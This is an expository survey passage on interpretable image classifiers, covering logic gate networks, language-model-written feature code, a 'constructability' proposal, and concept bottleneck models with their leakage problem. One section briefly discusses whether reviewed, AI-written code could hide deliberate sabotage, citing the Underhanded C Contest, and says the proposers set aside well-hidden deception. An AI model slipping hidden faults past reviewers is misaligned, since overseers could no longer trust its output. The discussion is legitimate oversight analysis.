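A four-row table fully describes each logic gate. Together, the gates describe the network's behaviour exactly for every input, with no weights to interpret. But the network has 61 million gates, which would fill 1.22 million pages at 50 gates per page. Recording which of the 16 possible gates each unit uses takes up to 244 million bits, compared with about 40 bits of surprise for ARC's ten-parameter network.

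In the random design, the circuit behind each output gate is small enough to trace, but the network as a whole is still hard to interpret. Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, point out that with six layers an output gate can depend on at most 2⁶ = 64 input bits, so a reader could follow all 63 gates involved. But their smaller network has 64,000 outputs. With ten classes, 6,400 such circuits would contribute to each class's score, and none of them has to correspond to anything a person would name.

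The limit of 64 bits probably also reduces accuracy. Brändle and colleagues suspect that this is one reason logic gate networks fall behind an ordinary network on small ImageNet photographs with more than 100 classes. The convolutional networks are 23 gates deep, so up to 2²³ (8.4 million) paths can lead from the input to a single output. They are more accurate partly because each output can combine more of the image, but this also makes an output impossible to trace by hand.

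The choice of gates also makes the network hard to read as rules. In a four-layer CIFAR-10 network from 2022, the most common gates in the last layer were XOR and its negation. Changing one input of an XOR from 0 to 1 raises the output if the other input is 0 and lowers it if the other is 1, whereas the same change in an AND never lowers the output. "If $a$ then $b$", the gate closest to an everyday rule, was rare.

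A classifier made of simple parts is not necessarily transparent. This is clearest when a standard network is translated into logic gates, which is how digital hardware runs every network. Petersen and colleagues count 1.78 billion gates for XNOR-Net, a neural network with very coarse weights that reaches 86.28% accuracy. The translation does not make XNOR-Net transparent, although all its parts are now AND, OR and similar gates. Similarly, a ResNet is not transparent just because its multiplications and additions are simple.

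Engineers can understand chips with billions of gates because they build them from adders, memories and other blocks with known functions, so they don't have to read each gate. In a trained gate network, someone would have to find such blocks, and the random wiring gives little reason to expect them.

Writing a classifier as logic may help computers check it more than it helps people understand it. Petersen and colleagues say that related networks built from truth tables allow efficient formal verification, although the larger of the two they list reaches only 70.75% on CIFAR-10. As with the proved circuits, a guarantee about small changes to a photograph wouldn't explain why its label is "cat".

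### Features written by a language model

A language model can write the parts of a readable model so that each has a stated function. In a LeaPR (learned programmatic representation) model, each feature is a Python function that takes an image and returns a number, with a one-line description of what it measures. Decision trees then combine the numbers. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) proposes two ways to create the features.

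The first, F2, improves the whole collection at once:

1. Train a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, on all the features so far.
2. Measure how much the forest relies on each feature.
3. Show the language model some of the best features and some random others, with their scores, and ask for ten new ones.
4. Add these and repeat, for 100 rounds.

The program rescores every feature in each round. Otherwise the earliest features would keep high scores just because they were first scored against few others.

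The second algorithm, D-ID3, grows a single decision tree. At each of 1,000 steps, it finds the endpoint with the most errors and gives the language model the series of questions that leads there, along with the labels of some training images that reach it. The language model proposes new features, and the program picks the feature and threshold that best separate the classes.

For example, one endpoint in the digit tree contained mostly 8s and 5s. To tell them apart, GPT-5-mini wrote a 30-line function that uses a test a person might well have suggested. It counts the ends of strokes, which are ink pixels with only one ink neighbour. A 5 has open strokes, so it has more ends than an 8, which consists of closed loops.

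Both algorithms discard the trees they used along the way and train a final forest of 500 trees on the features.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| D-ID3, GPT-5-mini | 96.91% | 88.51% |
| D-ID3, GPT-4o-mini | 93.71% | 83.80% |
| F2, GPT-5-mini | 92.54% | 85.77% |
| F2, GPT-4o-mini | 89.26% | 80.26% |
| Random forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.29% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.71% | 89.54% |

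Only the best version beat a forest that used the raw pixels, by 1.3 points on digits and 0.2 on clothing. The convolutional Tsetlin machine did better on both. However, the language models had a serious handicap because they received no images and had to predict from labels such as "T-shirt" what would be visible in a small grey picture. Both language models were also small, and much stronger ones now exist.

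The method worked better for judging chess positions, where the pieces and squares are already meaningful. LeaPR models trained on 200,000 positions estimated who would win about as accurately as a transformer trained on 250 times as many.

Poesia and Sampaio did not test CIFAR-10. They expect trouble with more complex images because their method computes every feature directly from the input. A function for "wheel" can't use the result of a function for "circle", whereas later layers of a convolutional network can build on features from earlier layers.

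### When the names are readable and the model is not

The feature code often runs to tens of thousands of lines across hundreds of functions, and up to 50,000 lines for chess. The final forest has 500 trees, each up to 50 comparisons deep, so one prediction can involve 25,000 comparisons. The features are transparent by design, but their combination is too large to follow directly. To explain individual decisions, Poesia and Sampaio use SHAP values, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

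Even so, named features can make an error much easier to understand. Poesia and Sampaio trained a model to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background usually matches the bird. It correctly classified every land bird on a land background, but only 84% of those on water. For one of the mistakes, the descriptions of two of the three most important features mentioned vegetation. An attribution map could also have highlighted the background, but a person would have had to guess which property of it affected the prediction.

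This only works if the description is accurate. One of the printed chess features is described as a "weighted sum of attackers near each king", but the code counts only pieces that attack the king's own square, so the feature is zero whenever neither king is in check. It had the lowest importance in the forest of the ten features listed, so the error did little harm, but a reader who trusted the description would have misunderstood the model.

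### A proposal to build AI systems as reviewable code

Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, proposed in 2024 to build whole AI systems this way, an idea they call constructability. A language model would write and revise ordinary code instead of adjusting a network's weights. Each revision would be a pull request, a proposed change that others review and test before it enters the program. Developers would keep the powerful AI that writes the code in a secure environment and release only the reviewed program.

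Their best precedent is the chess program Stockfish, which used no neural network until 2020. By their count, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 between versions 1 and 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. They also make a rough upper estimate of how much code a much broader system would need. A person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines per concept, the system would need 100 million lines, about as many as they attribute to macOS.

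They admit that the plan depends on whether general, human-like performance requires a densely connected network, which is an open question. People had already written strong chess programs by hand, but not comparable programs for Go or for recognising photographs.

To explore this, they built a small image recogniser for one ImageNet class, which consists mostly of daisies. They started with a diagram of parts, in which petals and a central disk make up a flower head. An existing segmentation network cut the photographs into pieces. They sorted the pieces into petals, disks and so on by hand, because the AI models they had wanted to use for this were too unreliable. They then trained a small network for each part and another to combine the results.

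The flower-head detector reached 85%. The complete system reached 76% at telling the flowers from other images, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network and 50% for guessing. Dividing the task into named parts therefore lost more than a third of the ordinary network's advantage over guessing. The prototype still uses neural networks to recognise the petals and disks, so it tests the diagram of parts more than the idea of replacing a network with a program.

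One objection is that such programs would become too large to review. Gédéon and Segerie saw signs of this when they asked the language model Claude to extend a diagram of parts to cover new training images, and the diagram grew in proportion to the number of images. They suggest having the model reorganise it regularly and keep only what matters. Stockfish shows that code can improve without growing, but chess has exact rules and a clear measure of success. LeaPR is less encouraging, since its chess code can be over three times as long as Stockfish's and is much weaker at choosing moves.

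Another objection is that readable code can hide faults. One critic pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent or seems to contain only an honest mistake. The critic argued that guarding against such code means guarding against all bugs. This might be possible with strict rules like those NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses for its C programs, which require a fixed limit on nearly every loop and forbid functions that call themselves.

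Gédéon and Segerie rely on several layers of checking: review by people and AI models, large numbers of automatic tests, and trial runs in simulation. They also assume they can neglect deliberate, well-hidden deception, which they consider an overestimated risk. This leaves the critic's hardest case unanswered. Their answer is more convincing for an image classifier that can only output one of ten labels, because deliberate sabotage matters less there than ordinary mistakes.

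However, strict coding rules would not catch every ordinary mistake. The chess feature that only detects checks, for example, has bounded loops and never calls itself. A good test would catch the mistake by checking whether the feature is still zero when several pieces surround the king but none gives check. A function meant to detect pointed ears in CIFAR-10 photographs needs the same kind of test, which would require someone to label the ears first.

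## Decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network called the encoder to help score an image for named concepts such as "pointed ears", "wings" or "fur". The model learns to detect these concepts, so nobody has to write a function for each one. A simple final layer then turns the scores into a class. This layer receives only the concept scores, which is why the design is called a bottleneck. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the term in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their models were about as accurate as standard networks at grading osteoarthritis and identifying birds, but both tasks came with concept labels to train on, and CIFAR-10 has none.

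### One decision and one correction

If $c_j$ is the score for concept $j$, the logit for class $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$\ell_i=b_i+\sum_j W_{ij}\,c_j$$

Each product $W_{ij}c_j$ is that concept's contribution. Designers often rescale the scores so that each concept averages 0 over the training images with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the tabby is playing with a piece of string, and the encoder mistakes the string for a leash:

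| Concept | Score | Weight for cat | Contribution to cat | Weight for dog | Contribution to dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Whiskers | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A leash | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A steering wheel | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | | 2.3 |

The model predicts "dog", and the table shows that the leash score causes this. A person who looks at the photograph can set the leash score to 0, which removes its contributions. The totals become 2.6 for cat and 0.8 for dog, so the prediction changes to "cat". The steering wheel adds a little to both totals because its negative score is multiplied by a negative weight. Papers usually display this as "NOT a steering wheel".

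*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of such a correction. An ImageNet model labelled a strainer "poke bonnet", a type of hat, with a score of 2.70 for the concept "a hat". Setting that score to 0 changed the answer to "strainer". Koh and colleagues found that such corrections can raise accuracy substantially, but each one requires a person who knows the right value for that image.

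Changing a weight in the final layer affects every image. Oikarinen and colleagues made five such edits, changing 10 of the layer's 4.5 million weights. The edits corrected the predictions for 38 validation images and made 17 correct predictions wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The gain is tiny, but few image classifiers let a person make such a repair by hand and know which weight to change.

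### Building the bottleneck without concept labels

Oikarinen and colleagues replace the missing concept labels with two pretrained models. The language model GPT-3 proposes the concepts, and CLIP, which matches images with text, estimates how well each concept fits each photograph. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Collect concepts.** For each class, ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Then filter the list.
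2. **Compute targets.** Run every training image through the encoder to get its features $f(x)$. Also run it through CLIP, and multiply CLIP's vector for the image by its vector for each concept's text. This gives a number for every pair of image and concept.
3. **Learn a projection.** Find a matrix $W_c$ that turns the encoder's features into concept scores, $W_cf(x)$, whose pattern across the training images resembles CLIP's.
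4. **Learn the final layer.** Fit a linear layer from concept scores to classes, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

For step 3, let $q_j$ be the list of the model's scores for concept $j$ on all training images, and $p_j$ the list of CLIP's scores for it. The program rescales both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry, and maximises the cosine of the angle between them:

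$$\text{sim}(q_j,p_j)=\frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot\bar p_j^{\,3}}{\|\bar q_j^{\,3}\|\;\|\bar p_j^{\,3}\|}$$

Cubing makes the strongest matches count most. An image three standard deviations above average gets a value of 27, and an image one standard deviation above gets a value of 1.

The filters change which concepts the classifier relies on most. In one CIFAR-10 run, GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts. The program deleted 3 for length, 10 for being too close to a class name (such as "a cat" and "a plane"), and 10 as near-duplicates, such as "the ocean" beside "the sea". It dropped 7 more because CLIP hardly found them in the training images, and 5 because the projection could not reproduce CLIP's scores, leaving 142. Without the filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car", which explain nothing. With them, the largest weights were on "four wheels" and "a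 steering wheel".

The last two rounds deleted "legs", "long legs", "passengers" and "a wheel", among other concepts, though a person might well use these to tell the ten classes apart. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP responds weakly to such low-resolution images. "A steering wheel" was kept, although one would rarely be visible inside a car 32 pixels wide. The concept's score probably reflects how much the whole picture looks like a car.

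### The result on CIFAR-10

The model behind the main result has 128 concepts and reached 86.40% accuracy. It uses CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, pretrained on a large collection of captioned images.

| Model on the same CLIP encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 88.80% |
| Standard classifier with a sparse final layer | 82.96% |
| Concept bottleneck, sparse final layer | 86.40% |
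| Concept bottleneck, full final layer | 87.50% |

The bottleneck therefore lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, though Oikarinen and colleagues took the 88.80% from earlier work. The sparse final layer keeps 25 to 35 weights per class, or about 300 in total, so a person can read all of it. At similar sparsity, the concept scores gave accuracy more than three points higher than the encoder's own features did.

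All four accuracies are below that of a ResNet-20, even though this encoder is pretrained. Much of the difference comes from the choice of encoder, since an ordinary linear classifier on a newer CLIP encoder gets about 94.6%.

### How a score can carry more than its name

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' names. Suppose a set of photographs is half cats and half dogs, and every animal has visible whiskers. The true value of "whiskers" can't distinguish them. But if the encoder gives every cat a whiskers score of 0.9 and every dog 0.8, the final layer can separate them perfectly. A reader would see the incorrect explanation "cat, because of the whiskers".

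Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define the amount of leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat c,c)$$

where $y$ is the class, $c$ the true concept values, $\hat c$ the model's scores, and $H$ the uncertainty that remains, which can be measured in bits. In the whiskers example, the true values leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

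### Why random directions are enough

An extreme form of leakage can occur without any meaningful concepts. Let $z$ be the encoder's $d$ features for an image, and let $W$ be any linear classifier on them, with logits $Wz$. If we replace the concept layer with $k$ random directions, the rows of a matrix $R$, the "concept scores" are $c=Rz$.

If $k$ is at least $d$, random directions almost certainly cover the whole feature space. The matrix $R^+=(R^{\top}R)^{-1}R^{\top}$ then undoes $R$, which means that $R^+R$ is the identity. Giving the final layer the weights $V=WR^+$ produces

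$$Vc=WR^+Rz=Wz$$

These are exactly the original logits. For example, take two features and a classifier that computes $z_1-z_2$. Call the random direction (2, 1) "wings" and the random direction (1, 3) "a steering wheel". The two scores are $2z_1+z_2$ and $z_1+3z_2$, and

$$0.8\,(2z_1+z_2)-0.6\,(z_1+3z_2)=z_1-z_2$$

A reader would conclude that wings count for the class and steering wheels count against it. This explanation would be nonsense, even though the classifier worked perfectly.

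With fewer directions than features, the copy is only approximate. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove that the average squared error for one logit with weights $w$ is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac kd\Big)\|w\|^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. This limit falls steadily as directions are added and reaches zero at $k=d$, but the real error can be much smaller. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that if all the features lie in a subspace with only $m$ dimensions, $m$ random directions are enough for an exact copy. Since a trained network's features tend to vary in far fewer ways than their number suggests, a modest list of concepts may be enough.

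A similar problem arises when the concept layer is trained. If the concept layer and the final layer are both linear, as in the label-free design, they multiply out to a single linear layer on the encoder's features. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models exceeded 85% on 100 ImageNet classes even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. The paper concludes that the concept layer is redundant, but this is strictly true only with enough concepts and an unrestricted final layer. The copying weights $WR^+$ are generally all nonzero, so a final layer limited to 30 nonzero weights per class usually cannot reproduce them.

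The argument shows that a model with meaningless scores can be about as accurate, so accuracy is hardly evidence that the names are right. It doesn't prove that the scores in any particular model are meaningless.

### Sixty random phrases on CIFAR-10

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a CLIP encoder that outputs 512 features. They compared real concepts with random concepts, each a string of one to five dictionary words, in two designs. One, the flat design, is an ordinary bottleneck in which every concept can affect every class.

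The hierarchical design is a small decision tree with four branching points, each with its own share of the concepts. The first splits the probability between animals and vehicles, and the later ones narrow the choice. The probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned factor for each class.

| Design, with 60 concepts | Random phrases | Real concepts |
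|---|---|---|
| Flat | 89.20% | 90.93% and 91.15% |
| Hierarchical | 76.46% | 91.59% |

The two figures for the flat design come from two existing ways of choosing real concepts. Either way, real concepts improved accuracy by no more than two percentage points over random phrases. An unrestricted linear classifier on the same features reached 94.59%. The flat design reached 91.26% with 128 random phrases, which matches the number of real concepts in the label-free model. This was slightly more accurate than the flat design with 60 real concepts.

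Random phrases did much worse in the hierarchical design because each branching point has only about 15 of them. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point 64 random phrases, accuracy rose to 88.94%, close to the 89.68% of a flat model with 64. The tree therefore limits leakage mainly by restricting the number of concepts at each branching point.

The 15-point gap between real and random concepts also overstates how much the tree's accuracy depends on the concepts' meaning. The program chose the real concepts for how well they separate the classes, but apparently drew the random phrases without this selection. In a separate comparison, a tree with real concepts picked at random reached 81.25%, and one with carefully selected concepts reached 92.26%. By this rough comparison, about five points of the gap come from using real concepts and the rest from selecting them well.

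In one example, a photograph of a cat, the tree's decision was easier to follow than the flat model's. The strongest concepts in the flat model included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". The tree used "facial markings" and "fur texture" to choose the animal branch, "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" to rule out frogs, birds and deer, and finer descriptions of whiskers to separate cats from dogs and horses. However, this path does not show whether the encoder detected whiskers in the picture.

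### Testing the names separately from the accuracy

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the images the classifier is meant for. They also tested layers of random directions on CIFAR-10, using the same type of CLIP encoder as the label-free model. Accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as the number of directions grew, and layers trained on named concepts were only marginally more accurate than random layers of the same size.

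They therefore propose several measures that don't depend on the accuracy of the trained classifier:

- **A fixed final rule.** Replace the learned final layer with the correct rule from true concepts to classes, such as "red, striped and square means class 7". If accuracy collapses, the learned layer was using the scores for something other than what their names promise.
- **Errors in the concept labels.** Compare the labels used in training with the true ones, and check whether the mistakes correlate with the encoder's features. Random mistakes average out, but a labelling model that reports a boat whenever it finds water teaches the wrong concept.
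- **Distance between image sets.** Some designers learn concepts from a separate, labelled collection of images. Train a simple classifier to tell that collection from the target images, and compute $2(1-2\epsilon)$ from its error rate $\epsilon$. The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never errs.

The fixed-rule test used synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes whose true concepts are known. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with concept labels from different sources.

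| Source of concept labels | Learned final layer | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

With 36 classes, random guessing would be about 3% accurate. With the learned final layers, the problem barely showed in the accuracy. This is strong evidence that a classifier can be perfectly accurate while its concept names are wrong. However, shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs used to train the labelling models, so the low figures may not apply to CIFAR-10.

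The correlation measure also looks less reliable than the fixed rule. Grounding DINO's labels scored slightly better on it than the other two models' labels (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, where lower is better), although the classifier trained on them did by far the worst under the fixed rule. The distance measure did better, correlating above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy between image sets, and it needs no concept labels for the target images.

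Bird photographs labelled by experts give a more realistic test. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared the label-free method with a bottleneck trained on the experts' labels. The two named the species almost equally well, scoring 0.68 and 0.69 out of 1, but the label-free model scored 0.25 on concept accuracy while the expert-trained one scored 0.91. A model trained on Grounding DINO's labels scored 0.79 on concept accuracy, so a labelling model that fails on synthetic shapes can be fairly good on photographs.

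Low leakage doesn't guarantee correct names either. The label-free bird model's concepts were far less accurate than the expert-trained model's, yet its measured leakage was lower, at 0.01 compared with 0.10 on a scale up to 1. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a design called ECBM, which had almost no leakage because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

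Oikarinen and colleagues also showed raters the ten ImageNet photographs that scored highest for each concept and asked whether the concept's name fitted. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, modestly higher than the 3.65 for neurons of an ordinary ResNet-50 with automatically generated descriptions. Raters saw only the top ten photographs, so the ratings provide no evidence about the scores of the other photographs.

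To apply the fixed-rule test to the 86.40% model, someone would first have to create concept labels for CIFAR-10 and a rule that maps concepts to classes.

### What the remedies cost

Limiting the number of concepts behind each class leaves less room for copying the encoder's features. Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, the average number used to predict a class. Wang and Paschke did this on CIFAR-10 with real concepts:

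| Effective concepts per class | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| No added limit (57 flat, 7 hierarchical) | 91.36% | 91.68% |
| 5 | 85.85% | 90.66% |
| 3 | 84.41% | 90.61% |

For the flat design, going down to five concepts per class lowers accuracy by 5.5 points but makes the names matter more. A penalty of similar strength reduced a flat model with 60 random phrases to about 37% accuracy, although the settings were not identical. Five concepts per class are also few enough for people to take in at a glance, unlike the label-free model's 25 to 35.

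Hard concept values are another remedy. The encoder must output 0 or 1 for each concept, so it can no longer encode the class in small differences, such as 0.9 versus 0.8. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard values still leaked class information, though less. On CIFAR-10, four binary concepts could leak the class, because their 16 combinations are enough to encode all ten classes if the encoder is free to assign incorrect values. Hard values also discard information about how clearly a concept appears in the image. With CLIP, choosing a threshold is awkward because the scores are so close together. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), CLIP's scores on CIFAR-10 average 15 on a scale where a perfect match would be 100, and nine in ten lie between 11 and 19.

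The tree loses little accuracy at this size, but it needs classes that divide naturally into groups. Accuracy also falls when the number of branching points grows and the number of concepts stays fixed. The tree cannot correct the encoder's mistakes either. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, Wang and Paschke's model activated "orange streaks", which weren't there.

Tapli and colleagues insert a ReLU into the concept layer so that it no longer merges with the final layer. They report that accuracy then depends on whether the concepts are relevant. However, the concept layer learns to imitate CLIP's scores, which are linear in CLIP's image features apart from rescaling, so the final layer may still be able to recover those features if the layer imitates enough scores closely. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalizes extra information in the scores during training,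 and reports less leakage in several designs.

Some designers instead add a few unnamed values beside the concepts to recover lost accuracy. This gives up the main benefit of a bottleneck, because part of each decision then bypasses the concepts. Debole and colleagues mention evidence that leakage can make a model more robust when people correct its concept scores. That may be a good reason to tolerate leakage in a tool that people supervise, but it doesn't make the explanations more accurate.

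### Whether an opaque encoder rules out transparency

Debole and colleagues describe concept bottlenecks as "explainable-by-design" because anyone can trace a decision back to the concepts that contributed most, but they call the part that extracts the concepts a black box. Oikarinen and colleagues write that the network below the concept layer is "mostly a black box", which is why they can repair a wrong weight but can only override a wrong concept score.

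One reason to call these models transparent is that the final layer's explanation is exact and people can act on it. The problem in the leash example would be much harder to diagnose in a ResNet. The bottleneck also splits the hard question of why the model answered "dog" into smaller ones, such as why it detected a leash. If each smaller question has a reliable answer, an opaque encoder may be acceptable, just as people trust a thermometer without understanding its electronics.

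The comparison with a thermometer holds only if the concept scores are calibrated. People have checked thermometers against known temperatures, but a label-free bottleneck gets its concept names from a language model, and its scores imitate CLIP. An exact final layer doesn't help if the score for "a steering wheel" actually measures how car-like the picture is.

A bottleneck model can also do nearly all of its classification in the encoder. If "a cat" were on the concept list, the final layer would only have to copy that score, and the model would be an ordinary classifier with an extra label. The filters remove class names like this, but there is no sharp line between "a cat", "feline features" and "pointed ears". The closer a concept is to the class, the less the final layer explains. The patch scores in BagNets are also opaque, but each can depend only on its own patch, whereas a score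 for "pointed ears" can depend on unrelated parts of the image, such as the carpet.

These models are probably best described as transparent from the concepts onward. The whole classifier would be transparent by design only if the encoder's computation also served as an explanation, which a CLIP encoder's does not. An exact pixel map for each concept score, such as a B-cos encoder could provide, would partly meet this requirement by letting readers check whether the score for "pointed ears" comes from the ears.
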